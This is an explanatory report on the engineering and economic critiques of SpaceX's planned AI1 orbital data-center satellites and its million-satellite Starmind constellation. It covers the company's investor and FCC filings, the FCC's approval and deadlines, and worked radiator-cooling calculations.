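# Engineering and economic critiques of SpaceX's AI1 orbital data centers

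## AI1 and the case for computing in orbit

An orbital data center is a group of solar-powered satellites whose computers run artificial intelligence (AI) work for customers on Earth. Several companies have proposed building them, and the largest plan is from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company. On June 8, 2026, SpaceX showed AI1, its first design for such a satellite. Each AI1 would carry roughly as much computing hardware as a single cabinet in an ordinary data center. SpaceX plans to make thousands of them and eventually run up to a million as one constellation, Starmind. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that licenses satellite systems, authorized Starmind on November 25, 2026.

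No AI1 had flown by early December 2026, so every number about the satellite is a design figure or a company target, and the dispute is based on physics, the record of older spacecraft and cost models. Critics, including engineers, astronomers, market analysts and some of SpaceX's competitors, question whether the company can cool the satellites, keep them working without repair, connect them and fly them safely, and whether it can do so at a price that competes with data centers on Earth.

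### The June 8 design

Musk presented AI1 in a half-hour video on X, three days before SpaceX was due to price its initial public offering (IPO) at a target valuation near $1.75 trillion. Tom's Hardware, in *Elon Musk's first-gen orbital data center craft spans wider than a Boeing*, called the timing no accident. TechSpot (2026) described the event as "as much an IPO pitch as a technical roadmap", but Quartz judged it the clearest look at the technology that investors had yet had. SpaceX's *STARMIND* web page has since repeated the video's main figures.

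In this report, "compute payload" means the electrical power available to the satellite's AI computers. Radiators are panels that shed heat into space as infrared light. Specific power is power per unit of mass, which matters because a rocket has to lift every kilogram.

**AI1 design figures (no measurements from orbit exist yet)**

| Feature | Design figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Span, unfolded | 70 m | SpaceX |
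| Height, unfolded | 20 m | SpaceX |
| Compute payload, average | 120 kW | SpaceX |
| Compute payload, peak | 150 kW | SpaceX |
| Solar array | 150 kW, at 250 watts per square meter | Quartz |
| Radiators | Up to 110 square meters, liquid, with redundant pumping loops | Tom's Hardware |
| Specific power | 70 kW per ton | SpaceX |
| Altitude | About 600 km | Tom's Hardware |
| Chips | Interchangeable modules from any supplier | SpaceX |

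AI1's span is slightly more than that of a Boeing 747-8. Musk compared its computing to a GB300 rack, a cabinet of linked Nvidia AI chips that draws about 140 kW on the ground. AI1's average power is about a seventh below that figure, and its peak is slightly above it. The solar array's rated output equals the compute payload's peak power, which seems odd because it leaves nothing for pumps, lasers and thrusters unless batteries cover the peaks or one of the two figures is imprecise.

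The design in the table is not final. In remarks quoted in BGR's *SpaceX's First-Ever Orbital Data Center Is Coming With A Powerful Payload*, Musk called it a "draft version of Version One" and said only that 150 kW at peak and 120 kW sustained seemed a reasonable place to start. In March, SpaceX had shown a much larger craft, longer than the 109-meter International Space Station, according to an overview from IBM.

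AI1's design may still accept chips from any supplier, but for now SpaceX intends to buy only Nvidia's. In June SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, said that the first units would use Nvidia hardware and that later ones would probably carry radiation-hardened chips from Terafab, a chip factory SpaceX is developing with Tesla and Intel. On the August 4 earnings call, Musk said that SpaceX had decided to build exclusively on Nvidia and that the satellite would be "essentially an optimized Vera Rubin NVL72 computer", a newer Nvidia rack of 72 linked processors (SpaceX, 2026).

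Musk also maintains that none of this is especially hard. SpaceX already runs Starlink, an internet service with roughly 10,200 satellites in orbit, each of which needs elaborate antennas that an AI satellite can do without. Of the two, "the easier one to design for is the AI satellite", he said in the video, as the Miami Herald reported in *Elon Musk shows detailed design of AI data center satellite*. He has a point about the antennas, but AI1 has to handle a large load of power and heat, which most of the engineering criticism concerns.

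### What a data center needs, and why anyone would move it

A data center needs electricity, and a GB300 rack draws about as much as a hundred American homes, day and night. Nearly all of that energy becomes heat in the chips, so a data center also needs cooling, which on the ground means fans, pumps and often water. The chips have to exchange data with customers and, because large jobs run on many chips at once, with one another. People also need access to the machines to replace failed parts and to install better chips every few years.

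Electricity is easier to get in orbit, but most other parts of running a data center are harder there. A satellite can get nearly constant sunlight in a sun-synchronous orbit, a near-polar path that keeps a fixed angle to the Sun. The Earth's bulge at the equator slowly turns the plane of the orbit, and at the right altitude and tilt the plane turns just under one degree a day, matching the Earth's progress around the Sun. If the plane lies along the line between day and night, the satellite hardly ever enters shadow, and no clouds or air block its sunlight. On the ground, clouds, air and night all reduce a solar farm's output, so a data center that depends on one also needs batteries or a grid connection.

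The rest of the case rests on the difficulties of building data centers on the ground. Michigan Public (2026) cited an International Energy Agency estimate that the world's data centers will roughly double their electricity use by the end of the decade, to nearly 1,000 terawatt-hours a year. In the same report, Philip Johnston, head of Starcloud, a startup that also plans orbital data centers, said that developers are quickly running out of places to build new energy projects. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026), a proposal for a lighter kind of satellite, adds water use, opposition from environmental groups and slow permits. A satellite needs no land or water, doesn't have to wait for a grid connection, and has no neighbors to object. SpaceX accordingly argues for orbit on speed as much as on price, calling it "the fastest way to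 scale" AI computing.

The company also claims that because heat radiates freely into a vacuum, AI1 needs no chillers or cooling towers and uses an order of magnitude less power for cooling. That may well be right, but it concerns only the electricity used for cooling. It could hold even if the radiators turned out too large or too heavy to be worth launching.

SpaceX's own business on the ground raises doubts about the argument from scarce power. The company had 1.4 gigawatts (GW) of computing capacity at the end of June 2026, up from 0.4 GW a year earlier, all of it on Earth. On the August call, Musk set a tentative target of 20 GW of ground power and cooling by the end of 2027, guessed that about 15 GW would actually arrive, and said the aim was to have far more power than chips to use it. He said the current bottleneck is memory chips, whose output grows by about 20% a year while demand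 grows by 200% or more.

If chips are scarce, putting data centers in orbit does not relieve the shortage, because AI1 needs the same chips as a data center on the ground. SemiAnalysis argues that demand can outgrow the power supply on the ground only if factories first make enough chips to create that demand. Forethought's researchers are more favorable to orbital computing but reach a related conclusion in *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* They think Starship, the large reusable rocket on which SpaceX's plan depends, could plausibly make orbital computing affordable at scale within three to five years, but that chip production may be the tighter limit by then.

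The case for computing in orbit looks weak while chips are scarce and power is still available on the ground, but it becomes much stronger if chip production catches up with demand and the grid does not. SpaceX is planning for the second scenario, at a scale far beyond its present 1.4 GW.

The promise of avoiding local opposition also holds only for residents, since other users of orbit object to the data centers.

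### The critics and their standing

In *Building data centers in space is an intriguing idea on paper*, Penn State engineers Bilén and Zuo (2026) acknowledge the idea's appeal but argue that major engineering challenges stand in its way. Sven Bilén is a professor of engineering design, electrical engineering and aerospace engineering. They wrote the article for The Conversation, where academics write for general readers, and the technology site Singularity Hub republished it on June 26.

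Critics broadly agree on what those challenges are:

- Heat is hard to remove without air. Ariel Ekblaw, co-founder of the space company Rendezvous Robotics, likened the servers to "little volcanoes", as Axios reported in *How data centers in space could become a reality* (2026).
- Radiation threatens the chips, which need shielding or error-correcting software, according to Scientific American.
- Operators will struggle to maintain and upgrade machines that no technician can easily visit.
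- Large radiators add weight, and a competitive orbital data center would take a very large number of launches.
- Training a big AI model ties together tens of thousands of chips, a job that separate satellites are badly placed to do.
- A million satellites would crowd an orbit where operators already have to steer around one another.

In the June video, Musk responded to concerns about crowding by saying that "space is really big", that a million satellites would have plenty of room, and that no other company has run a constellation as large as Starlink. Howell (2026), in *Elon Musk wants to put 1 million AI satellites in space*, contrasted these claims with numerous reports of Starlink satellites maneuvering to avoid other spacecraft and each other.

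Ars Technica has covered the subject closely without clearly siding with either camp. In March, a series there quoted the engineer Andrew McCalip as saying that orbital data centers were "not physically impossible" and that the economics were "really close", a passage that Six Colors reproduced in *Are orbital data centers economically viable?* (2026). *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026), Ars Technica's July analysis of the AI1 figures, put the full constellation at 120 GW and tens of millions of advanced AI chips, possibly as many as 100 million. That range is consistent with Musk's later description of the payload, since a million racks of 72 processors each would hold 72 million in total.

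Astronomers and orbital debris researchers are concerned about how a million more large objects would affect everyone else who uses low Earth orbit, the region up to about 2,000 km, or looks at the sky through it. This concern would remain even if AI1 worked perfectly. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026), one such study, accepts that orbital computing is a plausible route to large-scale power.

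Rivals' criticisms need more careful reading because several rivals want the same business. Starcloud has applied to the FCC for up to 88,000 data center satellites, and Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, has applied for 51,600. Google plans its own satellites under the name Project Suncatcher and also rents computing from SpaceX for $920 million a month. Sam Altman of OpenAI, whose chatbots compete with Musk's, called orbital data centers "ridiculous". According to The Decoder's *SpaceX wants to put data centers in orbit*, Bezos expects they may take up to 20 years to become cheaper than ground-based ones. Musk said in March that it might take two or three. Bezos's caution is harder to dismiss as rivalry because Blue Origin would gain from early success, though a company that is behind also has reason to play down the urgency.

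SemiAnalysis and Forethought have both built economic models. SemiAnalysis sells its model to clients, while Forethought's is on the optimistic side, especially about cooling. *Orbital Data Centers* (2026), a study of spacecraft constraints and economic viability, came from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which has built spacecraft for decades. The research firm Gartner wrote of "peak insanity" and expects orbital data centers to have no practical use for decades, if ever. In *Orbital data centers' feasibility gap is a governance risk*, Tokos (2026), at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, objects that SpaceX relied on an untested idea when it sold shares, and argues that space policy shouldn't rely on it too.

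### One satellite against a whole site

Bilén and Zuo remark that AI1 is 100 to 1,000 times less capable than a ground data center. The arithmetic is fair, since 100 to 1,000 times AI1's average payload power is 12 to 120 megawatts (MW), and many ground sites fall in that range. But the comparison sets one satellite against a whole site, and SpaceX plans a fleet. The ratio is better read as the number of satellites needed to match one ground data center.

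On that reading, the numbers are large but not absurd. SpaceX would need about 11,700 AI1s, somewhat more than all the Starlink satellites now operating, to match the 1.4 GW it had on the ground in June. The full million would supply 120 GW, while data centers in the United States alone may need more than 100 GW by 2035. SpaceX also chose to make each unit small. The lightweight proposal mentioned above describes a single 16 MW satellite, which would match about 133 AI1s and fall within Bilén and Zuo's range for a ground site.

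Power adds up across a fleet more easily than computing does. In a ground data center, layers of switches, called a Clos network, let any machine reach any other at high speed. Satellites would have to form a mesh, in which each one passes data to its neighbors by laser. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (Van Berkel, 2026) treats this as a key difference. It matters a great deal for training, but little for much of inference, the everyday work of running a finished model to answer requests, when the model fits on one rack. A thousand AI1s could therefore stand in for a 120 MW building for that kind of inference but fall well short of it for training, even with every satellite working as designed.

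## What SpaceX has told investors and regulators

SpaceX has described its plans for orbital computing mainly in the June video, the prospectus it filed before selling shares, and its license case at the FCC. Each has a different audience and a different penalty for errors. The three accounts differ somewhat on when the satellites will fly, which orbits they will use, and how many there will be.

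### The legal weight of each record

Musk made the video to promote AI1 to the public. Fraud law still applied because SpaceX was about to sell shares, but investors who sue over promotional remarks usually have to prove that the speaker lied or was reckless about the truth.

Exaggerating is riskier in a prospectus because, under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue over a significant falsehood or omission in the final version without proving intent to deceive. The company's directors and banks may also have to pay. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share sales, reviews these filings but doesn't vouch for them. SpaceX states on the cover of its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the June 1 version, that the SEC has not "passed on the adequacy or accuracy" of the document.

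SEC rules also require a company to list the main risks of buying its shares. Under the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, judges often dismiss a claim over a failed forecast if the company had specifically warned of the cause. Congress created a broader protection for forecasts in 1995 but excluded initial public offerings, so it could cover Musk's remarks on the August earnings call but not the forecasts in the prospectus. SpaceX therefore had good reason to word its warnings strongly, which makes them poor evidence that its managers privately expect to fail.

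SpaceX puts "we believe" in front of many of its largest claims about orbital computing. This wording matters because the Supreme Court ruled in 2015, in a case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, that an honest opinion in a registration statement isn't a false statement merely because it turns out wrong. SpaceX omits "we believe" when it states that solar arrays in space can produce more than five times as much energy per unit of area as arrays on the ground.

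The FCC prohibits applicants from deliberately misleading it and requires them to have a reasonable basis for the facts they put in writing. That rule does little to restrain plans and arguments, which fill much of a contested license file. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), filed on March 16 in reply to objectors, says that rockets like Starship can put "millions of tons of mass per year" into orbit once they fly at full rate. In June, SpaceX told investors that its Falcon rockets had launched about 7,400 metric tons in the company's history.

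### The prospectus

Orbital computing is a large part of the growth plan SpaceX presented to investors. In its prospectus summary, SpaceX describes constellations of "potentially millions of satellites" and says it believes they will handle energy-intensive work, such as inference, "at far greater scale and efficiency than terrestrial alternatives". Starlink would connect the satellites to customers.

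SpaceX's goal is bigger than Starmind. Citing the filing, industry analyst Glenn Canales reports in the Satellite Insights briefing *Starmind* (2026) that the company aims to deploy 100 GW of orbital computing a year, which SpaceX says "will require thousands of launches per year". At 120 kW each, that is about 833,000 AI1s a year, enough to use up SpaceX's entire FCC authorization in a little over 14 months. To sustain that rate, SpaceX would need either satellites far more powerful than AI1 or more licenses.

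SpaceX is much less optimistic in its risk factors, where it warns that orbital AI compute "may not achieve commercial viability" and that nobody has operated it before. Tokos objects that SpaceX relied on an untested idea when it sold shares. As a complaint about candor, this looks weak, because the company told buyers that the idea was untested. But the warnings don't settle how much of the company's value should rest on such an idea.

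SpaceX also told investors that Starship is "the key enabler of our long-term growth strategy". The company spent $3.0 billion developing the rocket in 2025 and $930 million in the first quarter of 2026. It aims to cut the cost of reaching orbit by at least 99% from a historical average of $18,500 per kilogram, which would mean $185 or less. The current version is designed to carry 100 metric tons, but SpaceX defines payload capacity in the glossary as "theoretical" and based on computer simulations.

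SpaceX told investors that it expected to launch two new kinds of Starlink satellites on Starship before its AI satellites. It expected to start launching the next generation of internet satellites in the second half of 2026, satellites for mobile phones in 2027, and AI satellites "as early as 2028". If Starship is late, all three will compete for its first flights, and the Starlink satellites belong to a business that already made an operating profit of $4.4 billion in 2025.

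The AI business, by contrast, lost $6.4 billion that year on revenue of $3.2 billion. Its capital spending was $12.7 billion in 2025 and $7.7 billion in the first three months of 2026. All of SpaceX's computing capacity was still on the ground at the end of June, so these figures reflect the company's cost of building AI capacity on Earth and are of very little use for estimating the cost in orbit.

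SpaceX's listed sources for its market and industry data include an article on data centers in space by Philip Johnston, the head of Starcloud. SpaceX says it didn't commission any of the listed reports, but Johnston isn't a neutral authority, since Starcloud also hopes to sell data centers in space.

### The application and the objections

On January 30, 2026, SpaceX asked the FCC to approve up to a million satellites at altitudes from 500 to 2,000 km, some in sun-synchronous orbits and others in orbits tilted 30 degrees from the equator. It planned to use different versions of the satellite at different altitudes, so the FCC was not reviewing a single settled design. SpaceX applied three days before its merger with Musk's AI company, xAI, took effect and more than four months before it showed AI1. The FCC opened the application for comment on February 4 with a public notice, *Space Bureau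 Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026).

SpaceX also asked for exemptions from several of the FCC's usual requirements:

- The FCC normally considers applications for the same frequencies together, in what it calls a processing round. SpaceX wanted the agency to consider its application alone.
- Operators of large constellations have to launch their satellites by set dates. SpaceX asked to have no deadlines at all.
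- Operators also post a surety bond, money they lose if they don't build the system. SpaceX asked to post none.
- Applicants fill in a standard form on their radio beams and orbital planes. SpaceX asked to leave out some of the details.

Objections were due on March 6. Amazon and Viasat, which run competing satellite services, and the American Astronomical Society asked the FCC to deny the application. NASA asked SpaceX to consider the effects on its missions. Blue Origin wanted the FCC to state in the license that it gave SpaceX no rights to particular orbits.

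Amazon argued that the plan was speculative, unlikely to happen, and anticompetitive. In its March 16 reply, SpaceX called this a contradiction, but a company can hurt competitors by reserving orbits and frequencies that it never uses. SpaceX argued more persuasively that it would have nothing to hoard because it sought no exclusive right to any orbit or frequency. Blue Origin could reasonably respond that a million satellites would take up room even if the license were not exclusive.

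SpaceX answered the charge of speculation by pointing to its record as operator of the largest satellite constellation in history and to Amazon's failure to launch its own satellites on time. As evidence of Amazon's delays, it cited a March 11 post on X by the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, written while Amazon's petition was pending before the agency. Carr had criticized Amazon for filing petitions when it was about to fall roughly 1,000 satellites short of a deadline. SpaceX's record with Starlink is good evidence that it can build and launch satellites in bulk, but it doesn't show that a satellite carrying an AI rack will work.

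The same reply includes a table of orbits that is hard to reconcile with the prospectus. In SpaceX's "representative" layout of 998,240 satellites, only half would be in sun-synchronous orbits. The other half would be in orbits tilted by about 30 degrees, where a satellite at the listed altitudes passes through the Earth's shadow on every orbit and can spend about a third of its time there. Yet the prospectus summary places SpaceX's AI satellites in sun-synchronous orbit and lists continuous sunlight among the main advantages of space. The lowest satellites in the layout would be at 686 km, well above the roughly 600 km that press reports give for AI1. The layout doesn't commit SpaceX to these orbits, and the company may have changed its plans between March and June.

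### What the FCC examined

The FCC's Space Bureau approved Starmind on November 25 in order DA 26-1273 and rejected the petitions from Amazon, Viasat and the astronomers. According to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026), the approval was partial and conditional, and the agency deferred the rest. SpaceX may use six groups of orbits between 500 and 1,002 km. The upper limit matches that of its March layout, so the company probably lost little that it planned to use. Szondy's *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (2026) gives the satellites' size as 70 to 75 m, which fits AI1.

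The FCC's main job in such a case is to manage radio frequencies. *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) explains that the agency assigns frequencies so users don't interfere with one another, and sets deployment deadlines so no operator holds frequencies that others could use. Starmind needs very little radio spectrum because lasers would carry nearly all its data. EconoTimes reports that SpaceX is allowed to use radio only for backup and emergency links to monitor and command the satellites. It must not interfere with other users and has no protection from interference by them. The band for signals to the ground is half as wide as the one in the February notice.

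The FCC accepted SpaceX's plan for avoiding orbital debris only for altitudes below 600 km. Canales points out that SpaceX's own layout puts nearly all the satellites higher than that. Even with its license, SpaceX therefore still has to satisfy the agency about debris in most of the orbits it wants.

The FCC ruled that environmental and astronomical effects were outside its jurisdiction and did not consider them. SpaceX had argued that the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes US agencies study the effects of their decisions, doesn't cover activity in space, and that other agencies already review launches. The second argument is fair for launches but doesn't address the brightness of the satellites. SpaceX told the FCC that it aims for visual magnitude 7, which is slightly too faint for the naked eye and is a threshold astronomers recommend. The American Astronomical Society, in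 a statement that Smith quotes, wants the FCC to consider the matter because no other licensing agency can.

The FCC also did not consider whether Starmind would make money. According to Canales, it said that the commercial viability of orbital data centers was not for it to decide. Canales, who used to work at Viasat, one of the losing petitioners, expects a demonstration and perhaps a pilot fleet, but nothing close to a million satellites. Grantham-Philips (2026) reported in *FCC says SpaceX can deploy 1 million satellites for data centers* that Adam Becker, an astrophysicist and author, called the plan "a fantasy" on the day of the approval.

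The FCC declined to judge whether the project was viable, which is reasonable for an agency that manages frequencies. But it also said that the project could attract investment and support American leadership in AI, and Carr announced "a bold new frontier". Those benefits will come only if the satellites work and customers pay for them, neither of which the agency assessed. The approval removes a legal obstacle but is not evidence that AI1 can stay cool or cover its costs. Investors seem to have taken it calmly, with SpaceX's shares rising 1.3% that day.

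Canales also stresses that the FCC's new rules require no bond from systems outside a processing round. But under the rules in force when SpaceX applied, the bond would have been at most $5 million, a trivial sum for a company of SpaceX's size.

### When the satellites are due

The FCC did not give SpaceX the exemption from deadlines it sought, but the deadlines it set are generous. Its older rule for large constellations required operators to deploy half their satellites within six years and all of them within nine. For Starmind, the FCC requires only one satellite in the first seven years.

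| Step | Date | Where the date comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | Early 2027 | June video and press reports |
| Volume production | Late 2027 | June video and press reports |
| First deployment | "As early as 2028" | Prospectus |
| One satellite | November 25, 2033 | FCC deadline |
| 100,000 satellites | November 25, 2035 | FCC deadline |
| 500,000 satellites | November 25, 2038 | FCC deadline |
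| Full constellation | November 25, 2040 | FCC deadline |

The 2027 and 2028 dates can both be right. SpaceX could build satellites in late 2027 and launch them in 2028, and a prototype need not count as the start of deployment. But SpaceX gave the later date in the document with the heavier penalties, and even there it wrote "as early as", so 2028 is the soonest that deployment might begin. That makes 2028 the better single date to use, as the optimistic end of a range.

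The FCC's intervals of seven, nine, twelve and fourteen years match those that the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency that coordinates radio frequencies, applies to large constellations. The 2033 date is therefore not a forecast, and critics who cite it as a sign that the FCC expects a long delay are reading too much into it. The 2040 deadline likewise doesn't give supporters a construction schedule.

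The later deadlines are far harder than the first. If SpaceX waited until November 2033 to launch its first satellite, it would have to add about 137 a day to reach 100,000 two years later. Starting in January 2028 would lower that to about 35 a day. SpaceX would have to launch the last half million between November 2038 and November 2040, at almost 700 a day, unless it was well ahead of schedule by then.

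The coverage is less clear about what happens if SpaceX stops early. Neenan (2026), in *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*, reports that the company has until November 2040 to launch all one million, while Newsweek, in *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026), found no statement of whether it must launch them all. The two accounts are compatible if the deadline limits how long the permission lasts. When operators miss a deadline, the FCC has usually let them keep the satellites already in orbit but taken away the right to launch the rest. If it does so here, SpaceX could stop at a few thousand AI1s and lose only the right to launch more.

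### Figures still missing

SpaceX published AI1's dimensions and power in June but left out six figures that an engineer or investor would need to check the design. Some may eventually become public under the license. Newsweek reports that SpaceX must tell the FCC every January and July how many satellites it has deployed and how many it has removed from operation. Outsiders could use those counts to estimate roughly how long the satellites last. Until satellites fly, outsiders have to rely on the closest public figures.

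| Missing figure for AI1 | Nearest public figure | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Total mass | 70 kW per ton, or about 1.7 tons at average power and 2.1 tons at peak | Which power figure SpaceX used, and whether the ratio covers the whole satellite |
| Radiator temperature | Up to 110 square meters of radiator | How hot the panels run, and whether the area counts one side or both |
| Coolant | A liquid in redundant pumping loops | Which liquid, and how it behaves if a loop leaks or freezes |
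| Design life | None with the June design | How many satellites SpaceX must replace each year |
| Expected failure rate | One inactive SpaceX satellite in orbit as of March 2026 | How often AI hardware fails; the Starlink figure leaves out satellites that have already re-entered |
| Cost per satellite | A launch cost target of $185 per kilogram or less | The price of the chips, solar array, radiators and assembly |

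## Getting rid of the heat

SpaceX has not said how hot AI1's radiators would run, but the satellite's power and the radiators' area give a fairly good estimate. AI chips slow down or shut off when they overheat, so AI1 can run at its advertised power only if the radiators stay cool enough for the chips. If they do, the remaining concerns about heat are weight, reliability and cost.

### Why a vacuum insulates

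Cooling in orbit is harder than the cold of space can suggest. Ekblaw told an audience in New York that space is "not cold in the way that the common conception thinks it is", Axios reported. Peike Li, in a blog post on orbital computing, compares space to a thermos, which keeps coffee hot by surrounding it with a vacuum.

On Earth, a hot object loses heat by warming whatever touches it (conduction), by air or water flowing past and carrying heat off (convection), and by giving off infrared light (radiation). A satellite has nothing touching it or flowing past it, so it can lose heat only by radiation. SatNews' *The "Physics Wall"* (2026) calls the vacuum a "near-perfect insulator" for this reason.

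Cooling is limited by how fast a surface can radiate heat, and the low temperature of deep space makes almost no difference. By Li's figures, a surface at 77 °C gives off about 850 watts per square meter and receives about three millionths of a watt from deep space. SpaceX's statement that heat "radiates freely into the vacuum of space" is true in the sense that radiation needs no machinery, but it needs a lot of area.

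### From the chip to the radiator

In Nvidia's current racks, most of the chips' heat passes into cold plates, which are metal blocks that sit on the processors. Pumps push liquid through narrow channels in the plates to carry the heat away. In a ground data center, the liquid gives up its heat to outside air or evaporating water. In AI1, it would flow to large panels that radiate the heat into space, then return to the chips. Michigan Public called such liquid-fed panels the best solution.

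SpaceWar, a military space news site, argues that the heat a radiator can shed per square meter is "orders of magnitude too small for the heat density of a GPU cluster". (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips that do most AI work.) The mismatch is real, since a current AI processor gives off more than a kilowatt from a piece of silicon a few centimeters across, which is several hundred times the heat per unit of area that AI1's radiators would have to shed. But the cooling can still work if the radiator is big enough for the total heat, because the liquid coolant spreads that heat over a much larger surface, as a car's cooling system does for its engine.

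### The radiator calculation

The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the rate at which a surface radiates heat:

P = εσAT⁴

P is the radiated power in watts, A is the radiating area in square meters, and T is the absolute temperature of the surface in kelvin (the Celsius temperature plus 273). The emissivity, ε, is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect radiator. Good white radiator paint reaches about 0.9. σ is a physical constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power.

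The heat a panel radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so a fairly small rise in temperature lets it get rid of much more heat. Forethought calculates that a panel at 80 °C gets rid of 2.35 times as much heat as the same panel at 20 °C, although its absolute temperature is only a fifth higher.

For AI1 at its 150 kW peak, with 110 square meters of radiator, an emissivity of 0.9 and no heat arriving from outside, the law becomes 150,000 = 0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 110 × T⁴, which gives a temperature of 404 K, or 131 °C. If the panels measure 110 square meters and radiate from both faces, the area in the formula doubles and the temperature falls to 340 K, or 67 °C. At the 120 kW average, the temperatures are 382 K with one face radiating and 322 K with two.

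Radiators in low Earth orbit also absorb heat. Direct sunlight delivers about 1,366 watts per square meter, and the Earth reflects about 30% of the sunlight that reaches it and emits infrared like a surface at about −20 °C. White paint reflects most of the sunlight, and Forethought assumes a coating that absorbs only 9% of it. But the paint still absorbs the Earth's infrared, because a surface that emits infrared well also absorbs it well.

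At AI1's altitude, the Earth adds about 61 watts of heat per square meter to each radiating face of a panel perpendicular to the ground. Full sunlight adds another 123 watts per square meter to the face it strikes.

**Temperature AI1's 110 square meters of radiator would need (calculated)**

| Radiating faces and heat load | No outside heat | Earth's heat, panel edge-on to the Sun | Earth's heat, one face in full sunlight |
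|---|---|---|---|
| One face, 150 kW | 131 °C | 136 °C | 144 °C |
| One face, 120 kW | 109 °C | 114 °C | 124 °C |
| Both faces, 150 kW | 67 °C | 74 °C | 81 °C |
| Both faces, 120 kW | 48 °C | 57 °C | 65 °C |

A satellite that follows the line between day and night can keep its solar wings facing the Sun and its radiators edge-on to it, so the middle column of temperatures is the fairest for AI1 in that orbit. It is still slightly generous to AI1 because it ignores the heat the radiators would absorb from the satellite's own warm solar wings.

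### What the chips tolerate

According to Forethought, modern AI chips start slowing down at about 83 to 85 °C. The coolant must be colder than the chip to absorb its heat, typically by 15 to 25 degrees, so Forethought puts the maximum practical coolant temperature at perhaps 40 to 60 °C. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in January 2026 that the Vera Rubin racks, the kind SpaceX now plans to use, can run on water supplied at 45 °C; the water is hotter when it leaves the rack.

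A radiator with one working face would run far outside this range, even at average power with no outside heat. In principle, SpaceX could close the gap with a heat pump, which would move heat from cool liquid to a hotter radiator, as a refrigerator does. But to lift heat from 50 °C to 131 °C, even a perfect heat pump would use a quarter as much power as the heat it moved, and the radiators would have to shed that too. The solar array in the June design has no spare power for this at peak. Forethought also considered heat pumps and thought they didn't seem worth the trouble.

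SpaceX has not stated whether its 110 square meters of radiator counts one face or both. Notebookcheck's *SpaceX lists AI1 satellite cooling specs for Starmind data center in space*, which reviewed the company's website in July, gives only the area. The figure is almost certainly the area of one face, with both faces radiating, because otherwise the panels could not shed nearly enough heat.

*The Math Behind SpaceX's AI1* describes the radiator as dual-sided but seems to count only one face. It concludes that the radiator must reach about 134 °C, which is roughly the answer for a single face. That temperature would be correct only if the 110 square meters were already the total area of both faces. If 110 square meters is the area of the panel, the same calculation gives about 69 °C when both faces are counted.

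With both faces radiating, AI1 can shed its average heat load, but with little margin. Edge-on to the Sun, its panels would shed about 94 kW at 40 °C, 109 kW at 50 °C and 125 kW at 60 °C. Shedding SpaceX's 120 kW average therefore requires a surface at about 57 °C. That is close to the top of Forethought's range for the coolant, which has to be a little warmer than the surface it heats. The 150 kW peak requires 74 °C, which looks too hot to sustain, though the coolant and metal could absorb the extra heat for a few minutes. If the radiators fall short, the chips would probably slow down and the satellite would deliver less computing than its rating.

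SpaceX has since changed the numbers. *SpaceX Starmind AI Satellite*, a blog post by the retailer Basenor, reports that Musk confirmed an increase in peak power to 250 kW. Engadget's *SpaceX to use NVIDIA GPUs for its Starmind project*, written after the August earnings call, gives an average power of 175 kW, a 210 kW solar array and 1,700 square feet (about 158 square meters) of radiators.

The radiator area has grown almost exactly in proportion to average power. Each square meter would shed 1.11 kW on average, up from 1.09 kW in June, and the panels would run about one degree warmer. The results for average power therefore hold for both versions, and SpaceX's engineers seem to be designing for about 1.1 kW per square meter. Sustaining the new peak of 250 kW would require panels at about 86 °C, above the temperature at which the chips slow down, so SpaceX must intend the peak only for short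 bursts.

### Football fields and the space station

Bilén and Zuo estimate that a 10 MW data center in orbit would need radiators the size of two football fields, which means shedding about 0.9 kW of heat per square meter. AI1's June design would shed 1.4 kW per square meter at peak and 1.1 on average. At that average rate, 10 MW would need about 1.7 football fields of radiators, so the critics' estimate is fairly close to the company's figures.

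The comparison overstates the difficulty because it puts all the radiator area in one place. About 83 AI1s would supply 10 MW, and each would carry its own 110 square meters of radiator. Dividing the radiator among satellites doesn't reduce its total area, but it makes each piece small enough to fold into a rocket. Rebekah Reed, a former NASA official now at Harvard, told Michigan Public that massive radiators and solar arrays together mean either really large satellites or very large constellations. SpaceX has chosen a very large constellation. The full million satellites, which Ars Technica puts at 120 GW, would have 110 square kilometers of radiator under the June design.

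The other common comparison is with the International Space Station. Tom's Hardware, citing SemiAnalysis, reports that the station's external cooling system rejects roughly 70 kW from 422 square meters of radiator and cost up to $500 million. At peak, AI1 would shed about twice as much heat from about a quarter of the area, or roughly eight times as much per square meter.

Most of that gap comes from temperature. The station has to keep its crew and equipment near room temperature, and according to Forethought, the ammonia leaves its radiators at about −40 °C. In the simple two-faced case, AI1's panels would run at 67 °C at peak. Radiated heat rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so this difference gives a factor of (340/233)⁴, or about 4.5. The station's panels are warmer where the ammonia enters, so the real factor is probably between 3 and 4.5.

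Outside heat probably explains much of the rest. Heat from the Earth and Sun can offset nearly half of a very cold panel's cooling but much less of a hot panel's, and the eightfold figure doesn't include any outside heat for AI1. NASA also builds in margins for a crewed station that SpaceX can do without. Using Forethought's figure for a panel at 40 °C, about 81 square meters would be enough to radiate the station's 70 kW. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that AI1's radiators are too small, although the station's experience with pumps and leaks is still relevant.

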